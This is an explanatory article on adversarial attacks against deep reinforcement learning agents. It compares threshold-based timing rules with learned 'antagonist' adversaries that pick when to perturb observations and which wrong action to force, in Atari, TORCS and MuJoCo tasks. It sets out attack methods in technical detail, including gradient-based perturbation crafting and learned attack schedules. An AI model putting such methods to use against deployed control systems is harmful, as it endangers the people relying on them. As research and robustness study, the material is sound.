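# Learned adversaries that choose when and how to perturb reinforcement learning agents

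## What does it mean to perturb a reinforcement learning agent, and why does timing matter?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it reward. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network chooses the actions. Neural networks are known to be vulnerable to small, deliberately computed changes to their input that can change their output. Someone who can alter what a trained agent observes can therefore make it act wrongly. Because the agent acts many times in a row, the attacker has to choose when to alter its observations as well as how. Early attacks altered every observation or followed a hand-written rule. A learned adversary is a second model, usually also trained by reinforcement learning, that uses the reward signal to learn when to alter an observation, which wrong action to provoke,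 or both. *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced a model that learns both, called the antagonist. The agent under attack is called the victim, and its policy stays fixed throughout the attack.

### The agent and its task

Researchers usually model the agent's task as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. At each time step the agent observes the state and acts, and the environment returns a reward and a new state. An episode is one complete run, such as a video game from start to finish.

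A policy is the rule that turns what the agent observes into an action. A deterministic policy gives the same action for the same input, while a stochastic policy gives each action a probability, and the agent samples its action from those probabilities. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, often with the reward at step t multiplied by γ^t so that later rewards count for less. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return.

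The value function gives the expected return from a given state if the agent follows its policy. The Q-value gives the expected return if the agent first takes a particular action and then follows its policy. Differences in Q-values largely explain why timing matters. A mistake barely reduces the expected return in a state where all actions have nearly the same Q-value, but a single mistake can lose the game in a state where the Q-values differ widely.

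### What the attacker changes, and what the attacker knows

In many tasks the agent has no direct access to the state of the world and works from an observation of it, such as a camera image. The survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) separates attacks on the observation from attacks on the dynamics of the environment. An observation perturbation changes only what the agent observes, such as the reading of a car's distance from the kerb, while the actual distance stays the same. Altering the dynamics, for example by making nearby cars speed up, changes the world itself and so affects everything that follows. An observation perturbation affects the future only if it changes the agent's action at that step, so an attacker can perturb an observation without achieving anything.

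Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) studied a different kind of attacker in *Adversarial Policies*. This attacker controls another player in a shared game and can influence the victim's observations only through that player's moves.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the victim's parameters and can compute gradients, which measure how much the output would change for a tiny change in each input value. In the black-box setting, the attacker lacks this access and has to work from the victim's behaviour, or train a substitute network and hope that perturbations built on it also work on the victim. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, distinguish two degrees of black-box attack. In the milder one, the attacker knows the training algorithm and the network's architecture but not the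 random numbers from which training started. In the stricter one, the attacker does not know the training algorithm either. One attack can mix the white-box and black-box settings. For example, an adversary can learn its timing from rewards alone while the method that crafts each perturbation still needs the victim's gradients, so readers need to check whether each part of an attack is black-box.

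### The attack problem in full

Let an episode have L steps, and let π be the victim's policy. For each step t the attacker chooses a switch $k_t$, which is 1 if the attacker perturbs the observation and 0 if not, and a perturbation $\delta_t$. The attacker wants to solve

$$\min_{k_1,\dots,k_L,\ \delta_1,\dots,\delta_L}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{L}\gamma^{t-1}\,r(s_t,a_t)\right],\qquad a_t\sim\pi(s_t+k_t\delta_t)$$

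$$\text{subject to}\quad k_t\in\{0,1\},\qquad \sum_{t=1}^{L}k_t\le N,\qquad \|\delta_t\|\le\varepsilon .$$

The perturbation changes only the input to the victim's policy. The reward $r$ still depends on the true state $s_t$, which here is also the clean observation, and on the action the victim actually takes.

Two budgets limit the attacker. The perturbation size ε is the largest change allowed to one observation. The attack-step budget N is the largest number of attack steps (those with $k_t=1$) allowed in one episode. Setting N equal to L allows the uniform attack, which perturbs every observation; Huang and colleagues published the first attack of this kind. Sun and colleagues want N to be far smaller than L. Their formula includes N but not ε, and leaves the size of $\delta_t$ to the method that crafts it. Other papers usually bound the size as well, which matters when comparing attacks,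 because an attack that needs only two steps is less impressive if it can replace the whole screen at each of them.

The meaning of ε depends on the norm, the formula that measures the size of the change. The L∞ norm takes the largest change to any single pixel, the L2 norm is ordinary Euclidean distance, the L1 norm adds up the absolute changes, and the L0 norm counts the pixels changed. Huang and colleagues show the difference on an agent that plays the video game Pong. Under an L1 limit, the best perturbation added a false ball below the real one. Under an L∞ limit, it was spread over the screen and so faint that storing the image in the usual 8 bits per pixel would erase it. The agent missed the ball both times. The faint perturbation requires an attacker who can write unrounded numbers directly into the agent's input, which is much more access than tampering with a screen or camera would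 give.

The usual reason for keeping N small is stealth. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, argue that an adversary who perturbs every observation is more likely to be caught, and Sun and colleagues argue the same. Neither group tested this with a detector, so the link between few attack steps and stealth is a plausible assumption.

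### Why nobody solves it directly

At each step, the adversary can either attack or leave the agent alone, so the number of possible schedules doubles with every added step, reaching $2^L$ for L steps. For a driving episode of 400 steps, the length that Sun and colleagues report, that number has 121 digits. Even if the adversary must attack at exactly five of those 400 steps, there are still about 83 billion possible schedules.

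An attacker must choose the perturbations as well as when to apply them. A typical Atari agent takes in four images of 84 by 84 pixels, so the attacker has 28,224 values to set at each attacked step. Lin and colleagues classify the combined problem of choosing steps and perturbations as a mixed-integer programme, an optimisation problem in which some unknowns are yes-or-no choices and others vary continuously. Such problems are hard to solve in general. Each observation also depends on everything that happened before it, so a successful attack at step 30 changes which states occur from step 31 onwards. If an attacker scores each step of an unattacked episode and picks the N best, those scores may not hold once the attacks begin.

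Both groups therefore split the problem into choosing when to attack (the switches $k_t$) and how to attack (the perturbations $\delta_t$). In practice, choosing how to attack involves picking a target action, which is the wrong action the attacker wants the victim to take, and then finding a perturbation that causes it. The split makes the problem manageable, but it can miss the best combination of timing and perturbation, because whether a step is worth attacking depends on which wrong action the attacker can cause there.

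### Pong, step 84 and step 25

In Pong, each player slides a paddle up and down one edge of the screen to return a ball, and a miss gives the opponent a point. Lin and colleagues show two moments from one game. At step 84, the ball is close to the victim's paddle, and a small perturbation changes the victim's action from up to down. The victim then misses the ball. At step 25, the ball is far away, and a perturbation has no effect on the reward.

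The victim has plenty of time to recover from a wrong move at step 25 but none at step 84, so the Q-values of "up" and "down" are about the same at step 25 and very different at step 84. A uniform attack makes most of its perturbations at moments like step 25. Lin and colleagues based their strategically-timed attack, which picks moments using a threshold rule, on this contrast. They chose the two frames to illustrate the point, and the frames don't show how common decisive moments are in other games, or how to recognise one when there is no ball to watch.

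### Crafting one perturbation

Once the attacker has picked a moment, the rest of the attack resembles one on an image classifier, with the agent's actions in place of the image classes. An untargeted attack succeeds if the agent takes any wrong action, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the agent takes a particular wrong action, called the target action. The distinction matters more here than in image recognition, where one misclassification usually counts as much as another. Some wrong actions reduce an agent's return more than others, and an attacker who wants to lower the return needs to cause one of the more harmful ones.

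The fast gradient sign method is the cheap way to do it. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, start from the loss J, the number that training makes small and that grows as the network's answer moves away from the right one. Their method computes the gradient of J with respect to every pixel, keeps only its sign, and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss:

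$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big),$$

where θ stands for the network's parameters, x for the input and y for the right answer. The method needs one pass forwards and one backwards through the network. It works because tiny changes add up. If a unit in the network computes a weighted sum of n pixels, and the weights have average size m, then shifting every pixel the right way by ε moves the sum by εmn. With 28,224 pixels and an ε of 0.007 that comes to about 198m, where a single altered pixel would contribute around 0.007m. Random noise of the same size does far less, since its effects cancel on average. An agent has no list of right answers, so Huang and colleagues treat the victim's own top-rated action as the right one and push away from it. For a targeted version the attacker computes the loss for the target action instead and moves the pixels so as to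 lower it.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, point out that the fast gradient sign method aims at speed and not at the smallest possible change. Their own method looks for the smallest δ that produces a chosen target t:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_p+c\cdot f(x+\delta),\qquad x+\delta\in[0,1]^n .$$

The function f compares the network's raw score for t with the highest score among the other classes, and it is zero or below when t's score equals or exceeds that score. The constant c sets the weight given to success relative to perturbation size, and Carlini and Wagner search for the smallest c that still works. Schott and colleagues estimate that this search takes thousands to tens of thousands of backward passes per input. Carlini and Wagner report success on every image they attacked. Sun and colleagues chose the method for that success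 rate, though it was measured on image classifiers, not agents. The method sets no upper limit on size, so even the smallest perturbation that works may be larger than ε. Lin and colleagues therefore add a stopping rule. They target the action that the victim rates lowest and stop the search once the L∞ size is below 0.007 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), which is just under two of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image.

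### The test beds and the victims

Most of the early experiments use video games for the Atari 2600, a 1980s console. An agent receives the screen pixels and the score and returns joystick movements. *Learning to Play* (2026), a text on reinforcement learning and games, stresses that the agents learn directly from raw pixels, without hand-made features. The input is usually the last four screen images, shrunk and converted to grey. Lin and colleagues attacked agents in five games, including Pong. Sun and colleagues used Pong and Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks.

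TORCS is a car-racing simulator. In the version that Sun and colleagues attack, the victim observes sensor readings (speed, engine speed, distance from the centre of the road, laser range measurements) and outputs one steering value between −1 and 1. Its reward rises with speed along the track and falls with distance from the centre line.

MuJoCo is a physics simulator for robots. Sun and colleagues use four of its tasks: balancing a pole (Inverted Pendulum), moving forward on one leg (Hopper), running on two legs in a flat, cheetah-like body (HalfCheetah), and walking on two legs (Walker2d). The victim observes quantities such as joint angles and velocities, and outputs forces for the joints. One step lasts about 4 milliseconds of simulated time, so five attack steps last about 20 milliseconds.

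Four algorithms trained these victims:

- DQN (deep Q-network), which *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013) introduced, estimates a Q-value for every action, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate.
- A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic) trains a network that outputs a probability for each action, with a second estimate, of the value function, to guide it, while several copies of the agent gather experience in parallel.
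- DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) is for continuous actions: one network outputs the action itself, such as a steering angle, and another estimates its Q-value.
- PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains a stochastic policy and limits how far each update can move it from the previous one.

*Back to Basics* (2018), a study of other ways to learn Atari games, distinguishes DQN, which picks the action with the highest estimated value, from policy-gradient methods, whose networks output the choice of action directly. For an attacker, whether actions are discrete or continuous matters more. A joystick has only a few positions, so an attacker can target one of them, such as "down", just as it would target a class in image recognition. A steering angle varies continuously, so there is no short list of targets. Sun and colleagues state their condition for a successful perturbation only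 for networks that output action probabilities, although their DDPG victim in TORCS outputs a single number instead. The limit on perturbation size, ε, is also hard to transfer from images to other observations. Pixels all share one scale, so an ε of 0.007 means the same thing for each of them, but a MuJoCo observation mixes angles with velocities, and the same ε can be negligible for one and large for the other.

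## How were attack moments chosen before an adversary was trained to choose them?

Before researchers trained adversaries to choose when to attack, they used fixed rules. Under most of these rules, the attacker computes one number at each step, such as the victim's expected reward or its confidence in an action, and perturbs the observation when that number crosses a threshold. Researchers still use these rules as baselines, because training an adversary is only worthwhile if it does more damage than a rule that uses the same number of attack steps.

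### Every tenth frame, or when the value is high

Kos and Song (2017) ran one of the earliest comparisons of attack schedules in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies*. They attacked an A3C agent that played Pong from 42×42-pixel images, and made all their perturbations with the fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.001.

In one test, perturbing only every tenth frame was not very effective. In another, the attack computed a new perturbation every tenth frame and reused it on the next nine, which worked as well as computing a new one for each frame. Reuse saves computation, but the attacker still has to perturb every observation. The result also shows that a perturbation computed for one frame can fool the agent on the frames that follow.

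In their third schedule, Kos and Song perturbed a frame only when the A3C agent's value estimate for the clean image was above 1.4. They reasoned that the agent is then close to a reward, so a mistake should do more harm. This attack did much more damage than the blind attack on every tenth frame, even though the two used about 120 and 125 perturbations per episode, so the difference must come from which frames each attack perturbed. This is good evidence that timing matters, but it comes from one agent in one game, with a threshold that the researchers set by hand.

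The value function is still an odd guide to timing, because a high expected return doesn't mean that the next action matters. Suppose the agent has just hit a shot that its opponent can't reach. The value is very high, but nothing the agent does now will change the outcome. When the agent is scrambling to save a point, the value may be low even though the next action decides the point. An attacker would do better to measure how much the expected return differs between actions.

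### The strategically-timed attack

Lin and colleagues built such a measure from the victim's own output. For a policy π that gives each action a probability, they define the preference gap

$$c(s)=\max_a \pi(s,a)-\min_a \pi(s,a),$$

and perturb the observation whenever c(s) is at least β, a threshold that the attacker sets. If a well-trained agent gives every action about the same probability, they argue, then any action will do. If it strongly prefers one action, taking a different one should cost reward.

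Suppose a Pong agent chooses between up, down and stay. (The numbers are made up.) When the ball is far away, their probabilities are 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31, so c is 0.36 − 0.31 = 0.05. When the ball is about to reach the paddle, the probabilities are 0.95, 0.01 and 0.04, so c is 0.94. With β at 0.8, the attacker ignores the first observation and perturbs the second to try to make the agent choose "down", its least likely action.

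The gap depends on details unrelated to how much the choice of action matters. Kos and Song note that Pong offers six actions with only three distinct effects, because some joystick inputs do the same thing. If the agent splits its 0.95 probability evenly between two versions of "up", the highest single probability is 0.475. The gap is then below 0.48, so an attacker with β set to 0.8 does nothing, even though the moment is just as decisive.

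DQN outputs Q-values instead of probabilities, so Lin and colleagues first convert them with a softmax function, as Huang and colleagues had done in order to compute gradients for DQN agents:

$$p(a)=\frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{Q(s,b)/\tau}} .$$

The temperature τ controls how sharply the probabilities favour the best action, and both groups set it to 1. With Q-values of 2.0, 1.9 and 1.0, this gives probabilities of about 0.44, 0.40 and 0.16, and a gap of 0.28. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 raises the gap to 0.73. Multiplying all the game's rewards by ten would have the same effect, so a β that suits one DQN agent may be useless for another.

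Lin and colleagues tested the attack on DQN and A3C agents in five Atari games: Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Seaquest, Q*bert and Chopper Command. For each agent, they tried a range of β values and recorded the share of steps attacked and the reward the agent still earned. The lowest share that did as much damage as a uniform attack was, on average, 25% of steps.

This shows that most of a uniform attack's perturbations are unnecessary in these games. But 25% is still a lot of steps if the attacker wants to go unnoticed. The figure also comes from trying many values of the threshold β and reporting the best, whereas an attacker with only one chance would have to guess β.

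The strategically-timed attack did less well in a later test on Breakout, where He, Yu and colleagues (2026) used it as a baseline in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*. In the white-box setting, a DQN victim scored about 356 points without an attack, 34 under a uniform fast-gradient attack and 58 under the strategically-timed one. The timed attack also reduced scores less than the uniform attack for the other three victims. He, Yu and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of finding critical frames and setting a suitable threshold.

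### The enchanting attack

In the same paper, Lin and colleagues proposed a second attack, the enchanting attack, which plans over a longer horizon. It tries to steer the victim into a particular state, such as a collision with an obstacle, after H steps. The attacker first trains a model to predict future video frames from the current frame and a sequence of actions. The attacker then samples 2,000 action sequences, keeps the 400 whose predicted final frames are closest to the target, and samples again from a distribution fitted to those. After a few rounds, it picks the best sequence and crafts a perturbation to make the victim take the first action in it. It then observes the new state and plans again, so one failed perturbation doesn't ruin the whole attack.

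To avoid choosing convenient targets, the researchers played random actions for H steps from a saved point in the game and used the resulting state as the target. They then restored the saved point and ran the attack. For H below 40, the attack reached the target more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where randomly appearing enemies made the predictions less accurate.

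The enchanting attack perturbs every observation in the H-step window, so it saves no attack steps there. Its success rate also measures only whether the victim reached the target, and a state reached by random play isn't necessarily harmful. But the attack does let the attacker plan, by choosing a perturbation for where it leads several steps later, which the preference gap doesn't allow.

### The critical point attack

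Sun and colleagues combined this kind of planning with a small number of attack steps. Their critical point attack needs a prediction model, which takes a state and an action and predicts the next state. It also needs a divergence function T, a formula that the attacker writes for each task to measure how much danger a state holds. At each step t, the attack works as follows:

1. The attacker uses the prediction model and the victim's policy to predict what will happen over the next M steps without an attack, and computes T for the final state, $s_{t+M}$.
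2. The attacker lists every possible sequence of N actions that perturbations could force on the victim, with N no larger than M.
3. For each sequence, the attacker predicts the N forced steps, lets the victim's policy choose the remaining M − N actions, and computes T for the resulting state, $s'_{t+M}$.
4. If $|T(s'_{t+M})-T(s_{t+M})|$ exceeds a threshold Δ, the attacker carries out that sequence, crafting a perturbation for each action in it. If no sequence passes, the attacker does nothing and starts again at step t + 1.

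In TORCS, T is the car's distance from the centre of the road and N is 1. M is 3 because a bad steering action usually takes a couple of steps to show its effect. In one example, no steering action at step 36 would have moved the car far enough from its normal path, so the attacker waited. At step 64, one action led to a dangerous position at step 67, so the attacker attacked.

For Pong and Breakout, T is the distance between the paddle and the ball multiplied by the probability that the ball is heading for the edge the agent defends. Sun and colleagues also tried using the reward function as T so that the attacker would not have to write a formula, but reward predictions became inaccurate as the number of predicted steps grew.

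The rule's description has the attacker choose the most damaging sequence, but the pseudocode stops at the first sequence that passes Δ. The formula takes the absolute difference, so it would also flag an action that brings a drifting car back to the middle of the road.

Listing every sequence is practical only when N is small. Pong's six actions give 36 sequences of two steps and 7,776 of five. In TORCS, where steering is continuous, Sun and colleagues tested 200 evenly spaced angles. That is manageable for one step, but two steps would give 40,000 combinations.

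The attack also requires training the prediction model, which used about 20 million frames from the victim's own training. For the Atari games, the model predicts the contents of the console's memory instead of the screen, because the memory holds quantities such as the ball's position. An attacker who sees only what the victim sees would have to get those quantities another way.

The attack needed only two steps in Pong and Breakout and one in TORCS, where it usually made the car collide or lose control. Δ values between 9 and 56 worked in Pong and values between 23 and 43 worked in Breakout, while about 0.82 worked best in TORCS. If Δ is too low, the attacker settles for a weak opportunity, and if it is too high, no opportunity may qualify.

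The researchers checked the predictions on a sample drive in the TORCS simulator. They predicted the effect of each possible steering action at each step, then carried out the same attacks in the simulator from the same starting conditions. The attack identified critical moments with 81.5% accuracy.

### How much better is two steps than 25%?

Sun and colleagues compared the one or two steps their critical point attack perturbs with the 25% of steps that Lin's group reported, but those numbers measure different things. Their own experiments on Pong and Breakout give a closer comparison. The critical point attack perturbed two steps in each game, and to match it the strategically-timed attack had to perturb 9.0% of steps in Pong (at least six) and 4.5% in Breakout (at least five).

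These counts probably don't cover a whole game either. If six steps are 9.0% of the total, the total is about 67 steps, while a Pong episode in Kos and Song's experiments lasted around 1,250 frames, judging by their 125 perturbations at one every ten frames. Sun and colleagues say it takes two steps to stop the paddle from catching the ball. If that means two steps per lost point, an attacker needs about 42 attack steps to make the victim lose all 21 points of a Pong game. That would still be few, but the agent is less fragile than "two steps" suggests.

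### Why the preference gap picks the straight road

The gap between the attacks is much larger in TORCS. The strategically-timed attack compares action probabilities, which the original DDPG victim doesn't have, so Sun and colleagues trained an A3C driver that chooses among seven steering angles. Against this driver, the strategically-timed attack had to perturb about 80 of the 400 steps in an episode to match the effect of the critical point attack perturbing one.

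The researchers plotted both measures over the same drive. The predicted danger was high from about step 105 to step 135, when the car was close to a corner and unstable. The preference gap was high from about step 65 to step 95, when the car was driving straight.

This happens because the driver collects the most reward on a straight stretch and most strongly prefers one steering angle there. But a single wrong angle there does little harm, because the car has room to correct it. In the corner, the same mistake can put the car off the track. The driver may even be less certain in the corner if several angles would get it through.

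In Pong, the agent's certainty and the danger both peak just before the ball reaches the paddle. Sun and colleagues found that the two measures followed similar trends in the Atari games. The preference gap works as a timing rule when the agent's certainty tracks how hard a mistake would be to undo, which may not be true in a new task.

However, timing may not explain the whole difference between 80 steps and one. The strategically-timed attack aims for the action the victim's policy ranks lowest, while the critical point attack searches for the steering angle that moves the car furthest off course. Because the attacks differ in both timing and target action, the comparison can't show how much each contributes. Giving both attacks the same target actions would test the timing more fairly.

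### Six frames and a single pixel

Qu, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Minimalistic Attacks*, also chose moments by the victim's confidence, but measured it with entropy. Entropy is highest when all actions are equally likely and zero when one action is certain. They divide it by its highest possible value, so that for m actions

$$\zeta(s)=-\frac{1}{\log m}\sum_{a}\pi(s,a)\log\pi(s,a)$$

always lies between 0 and 1, and they attack when ζ falls below a threshold. In the Pong example above, ζ is about 1.00 when the ball is far away and 0.20 when it is close. Entropy takes every action into account, while the preference gap uses only the most and least likely ones. Both rest on the assumption that a confident agent has a lot to lose, so the straight road in TORCS should mislead them in the same way.

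The perturbations are very different from those of the earlier attacks. Each changes a single pixel, and the attacker has no gradients, so it can only submit images to the victim and read back the action probabilities. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and mutates the best candidates so far, searches for the pixel and its new value. The search stops as soon as another action becomes more likely than the original one, or after 400 queries. Starting from the perturbation used on the previous attacked frame made the search much faster, and sometimes that perturbation worked unchanged. This fits with what Kos and Song saw when they reused perturbations.

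The researchers attacked agents trained with four algorithms on six Atari games. In Breakout, changing one pixel in an average of six frames, about 1% of the 535 in an average episode, cut a DQN agent's score from 224 to 13.7. A PPO agent's score also fell sharply, after 27 attacked frames. One pixel is about 0.01% of an 84 by 84 image, so the perturbation is tiny in the L0 norm. But the attacker may change that pixel by any amount, up to turning it from black to white, so the perturbation can be as large as possible in the L∞ norm, and someone looking at the screen might notice it.

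The player has five lives in Breakout, so six frames is little more than one attack step per life. The critical point attack needs about as few, but this rule uses no prediction model or formula for danger. The results are not directly comparable because the victims and perturbations differ too much (DQN versus A3C, one unrestricted pixel versus a faint change to the whole input), and the attack on the PPO agent needed more than five frames per life. Still, a simple rule can be hard to beat in a game like Breakout, where the player loses a life by missing the ball and the agent's confidence rises just before it must hit the ball.

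Lin and colleagues found DQN agents more vulnerable than A3C agents in every game but Pong. Since A3C usually plays better, they suggested that stronger agents may be more robust. Qu and colleagues found a counterexample in Space Invaders. An agent trained with A2C, a close relative of A3C, scored higher than the DQN agent when neither was attacked, but its score fell faster as the attacker changed more pixels.

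In Pong and Seaquest, their DQN agents seemed to withstand the attack until the threshold was close to 1. They attributed this to how the softmax spreads probabilities when it converts Q-values, which leaves fewer frames below any given threshold. An agent can therefore look robust because the rule rarely triggers an attack, so it is better to compare agents at equal numbers of attack steps than at equal thresholds.

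### What each rule demands

The table lists what an attacker needs to choose the moments, but not what it needs to craft the perturbations. In the original experiments, every attack here except the one by Qu and colleagues used the victim's gradients to craft perturbations.

| Rule | Needed from the victim | Set or built by the attacker | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| High value (Kos and Song) | Value estimate for each clean observation | Threshold | Discrete or continuous |
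| Preference gap (Lin and colleagues) | Action probabilities or Q-values | Threshold β, and a temperature for DQN | Discrete |
| Low entropy (Qu and colleagues) | Action probabilities | Threshold | Discrete |
| Critical point (Sun and colleagues) | The action it would take in any predicted state | Prediction model, divergence function T, threshold Δ | Discrete, or continuous if divided into steps |

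An attacker can't always get action probabilities. A deployed system may output only the action it takes, and a DDPG agent doesn't compute action probabilities at all. The value estimate is no easier to get, because an agent needs it only during training.

The preference gap has no obvious version for continuous actions. A PPO agent that controls a robot typically draws each force from a bell curve, whose height is close to zero far from the centre. Subtracting the lowest point from the highest gives the height of the peak, which depends only on the width of the curve. Many implementations use the same width in every state, so the gap would be the same at every step.

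None of the three confidence and value rules directly controls the number of attack steps. If an attacker is limited to five steps, a low threshold may lead it to use them all on the first five moments that qualify, while a high threshold may leave some unused. The critical point attack fixes the length of each strike at N steps but still uses Δ to decide when to strike.

Fan, Lei and colleagues (2024) object in *Less is More*, a study of attacks on driving agents, that the preference gap and the critical point attack both need metrics or thresholds designed and tuned by hand, which makes them hard to apply to more complex situations. The divergence function is the hardest of these to design. Distance from the centre of the road is an easy formula to write, but it doesn't account for other cars, and a robot with many joints can fail in ways that no single distance measures. Sun and colleagues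 developed the antagonist attack, which learns from the victim's reward, so that the attacker would not have to write such a formula.

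## How does an adversary learn when and how to perturb?

The antagonist attack replaces the hand-written timing rule with a second agent, the antagonist, that learns from experience. At every step, the antagonist receives the same state as the victim, decides whether to attack, and picks a target action. Its reward is the negative of the victim's reward. It learns both when to attack and which actions to target in one training run.

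### The training loop

Sun and colleagues define the antagonist as a policy that maps a state $s$ to a pair $(p, a')$. The number $p$ works as a switch, and $a'$ is the target action. The attacker fixes the attack-step budget N, gives the policy random starting parameters, and runs episodes with the victim. At each step t:

1. The antagonist reads the state $s_t$ and outputs $(p_t, a'_t)$.
2. If $p_t > 0.5$ and the antagonist has made fewer than N attacks in this episode, the attacker crafts a perturbation to make the victim choose $a'_t$ and adds one to the count. Otherwise the observation stays as it was.
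3. The victim acts on the observation it receives. Call its action $a''_t$.
4. The environment returns a reward and the next state. The attacker flips the sign of the reward and credits it to the antagonist.
5. The attacker stores the state, $p_t$, $a'_t$, the flipped reward and the next state, and uses these records to update the antagonist's policy.

The count goes back to zero when a new episode starts. Training maximises

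$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\,r^{adv}_t\right],\qquad r^{adv}_t=-r(s_t,a''_t),$$

which is the same as minimising the victim's return. After training, the attacker needs only the first three steps.

In Pong, the victim loses a point some time after the wrong move that caused it, so the antagonist can't immediately tell whether an attack worked. Reinforcement learning algorithms are designed for such delays. PPO, which Sun and colleagues used to train the Atari antagonists, estimates the expected return from each state and makes decisions more likely if they turned out better than the estimate. Over many episodes, attacks just before the ball reaches the paddle turn out better than attacks when it is far away. PPO can also train the antagonist despite the hard cut at 0.5. The return jumps when p crosses that value, so the antagonist can't improve p by following a gradient through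 the switch. PPO doesn't need that gradient because, as a policy-gradient method, it uses only the probability of each output and the reward that followed.

A standard algorithm fits the attacker's problem because the victim's policy stays fixed. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024) gives the argument for an attacker who can perturb every observation. The environment and the fixed victim together form a new Markov decision process, in which the attacker's action is the false state $\tilde s$ that it shows the victim. The next state then follows

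$$\tilde P(s'\mid s,\tilde s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid\tilde s)\,P(s'\mid s,a),$$

and the attacker's reward is the negative of the victim's expected reward. The antagonist has far fewer choices than this. In Pong it picks a switch setting and one of six joystick actions, while an attacker who designs the false observation directly has to set 25,600 pixel values (Sun and colleagues' victims take in four images of 80 by 80). A separate crafting method takes care of the pixels.

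The paper gives the amount of training only for MuJoCo, where each antagonist trained for 8 million frames. If one frame is one control step of 4 milliseconds, that is just under nine hours of simulated movement. Sun and colleagues trained a separate antagonist for every N from 1 to 5, so an attacker looking for the smallest N that works has to repeat the training several times.

The loop makes some attacks hard to discover. If an untrained antagonist's p exceeds 0.5 half the time, it uses up its N attacks in about 2N steps. With N = 1, the chance that it still has its attack after 20 steps is about one in a million. Early in training, it would attack almost only at the start of each episode, when the ball may be nowhere near the paddle. It would have to learn to hold back before it could learn how useful a later attack is. An attacker could avoid this by starting with a low p or by starting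 episodes at random points, but Sun and colleagues mention neither.

Most of the stored records also carry little information about the target action. In an episode of 1,000 steps with N = 5, the antagonist outputs 1,000 target actions, but at most five can affect the victim. Once it has used its budget, p has no effect either. Fan and colleagues argue that the antagonist attack overlooks how sparse the perturbations are, which may lead to suboptimal attack policies.

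### One step for Hopper, five for HalfCheetah

The table shows how many attack steps each attack needed in Sun and colleagues' experiments. The antagonist's Atari figures are for one "life cycle", not a whole game.

| Task | Victim | Antagonist | Strategically-timed attack | Critical point attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | A3C | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Breakout | A3C | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Inverted Pendulum | PPO | 2 | not tested | not tested |
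| Hopper | PPO | 1 | not tested | not tested |
| HalfCheetah | PPO | 5 | not tested | not tested |
| Walker2d | PPO | 3 | not tested | not tested |
| TORCS | DDPG | not tested | about 80 (on an A3C driver) | 1 |

If a life cycle in Pong means one point, the antagonist needs about 63 attack steps to make the victim lose all 21 points of a game. In Breakout, where the victim has five lives, it needs about 15.

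The abstract, including in the published version, states that the antagonist needs fewer than five steps on the four MuJoCo tasks, but it needed five on HalfCheetah. The introduction's "within 5 steps" is correct. The difference is small, but the survey *Challenges and Countermeasures for Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) repeats the wrong figure for all four tasks.

The 25% of steps that Lin and colleagues reported is as poor a baseline for the antagonist as it is for the critical point attack. In Sun and colleagues' own runs, the strategically-timed attack needed six steps in Pong and five in Breakout, while the antagonist needed three in each. That saving is much smaller than a comparison with the 25% figure suggests. The critical point attack needed only two steps. Sun and colleagues explain that the antagonist needs more because it has to explore the states for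 a good strategy without domain knowledge.

They don't explain why the MuJoCo tasks differ so much. One likely reason is that the victim can recover more easily in some tasks than in others. In the standard version of Hopper, the episode ends when the one-legged robot falls, so a single badly timed force can deprive the victim of all later reward. HalfCheetah has no such rule, so the robot can stumble and keep running, and the antagonist has to do more to keep the return low.

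The step counts are also less precise than they look. Sun and colleagues averaged each result over 20 random seeds, but they set no numerical threshold for a successful attack. They looked for the number of steps that reduced the reward "significantly", and a stricter reader could get a higher number from the same curves. They also say that the antagonist can break down a robot's policy within 20 milliseconds, but this figure is the sum of five attack steps of 4 milliseconds each. Those steps need not be consecutive, so the whole attack may take much longer.

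A more serious problem is the lack of a comparison on MuJoCo. The strategically-timed attack can't be used there because its preference gap needs discrete actions, but an attacker could still force the same target actions at random moments. Without that test, we can't tell how much of the damage comes from learned timing. The Hopper result shows that one attack step is enough, but a strong enough wrong force might topple Hopper at almost any point in its stride, in which case the antagonist didn't need to learn when to attack.

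Sun and colleagues didn't run the antagonist on TORCS or on any DDPG victim, and they didn't run the critical point attack on MuJoCo, although their summary says that both attacks work on Atari games, TORCS and MuJoCo, and on A3C, DDPG and PPO victims. TORCS would have been the most informative test of the antagonist, because the victim's confidence there suggested attacking on the straight road instead of at the corner. An antagonist that learns from the return should in principle find the corner by itself.

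### What "without domain knowledge" means

The antagonist attack takes less work to set up because its training loop needs no divergence function, danger threshold or prediction model. The loop is the same for a video game and a walking robot.

However, the reward function still contains much of the knowledge about the task. In TORCS, for example, the victim's reward already penalizes the distance that Sun and colleagues used as their divergence function. An antagonist trained on TORCS would receive the same information through the reward, so the attacker wouldn't have to specify it.

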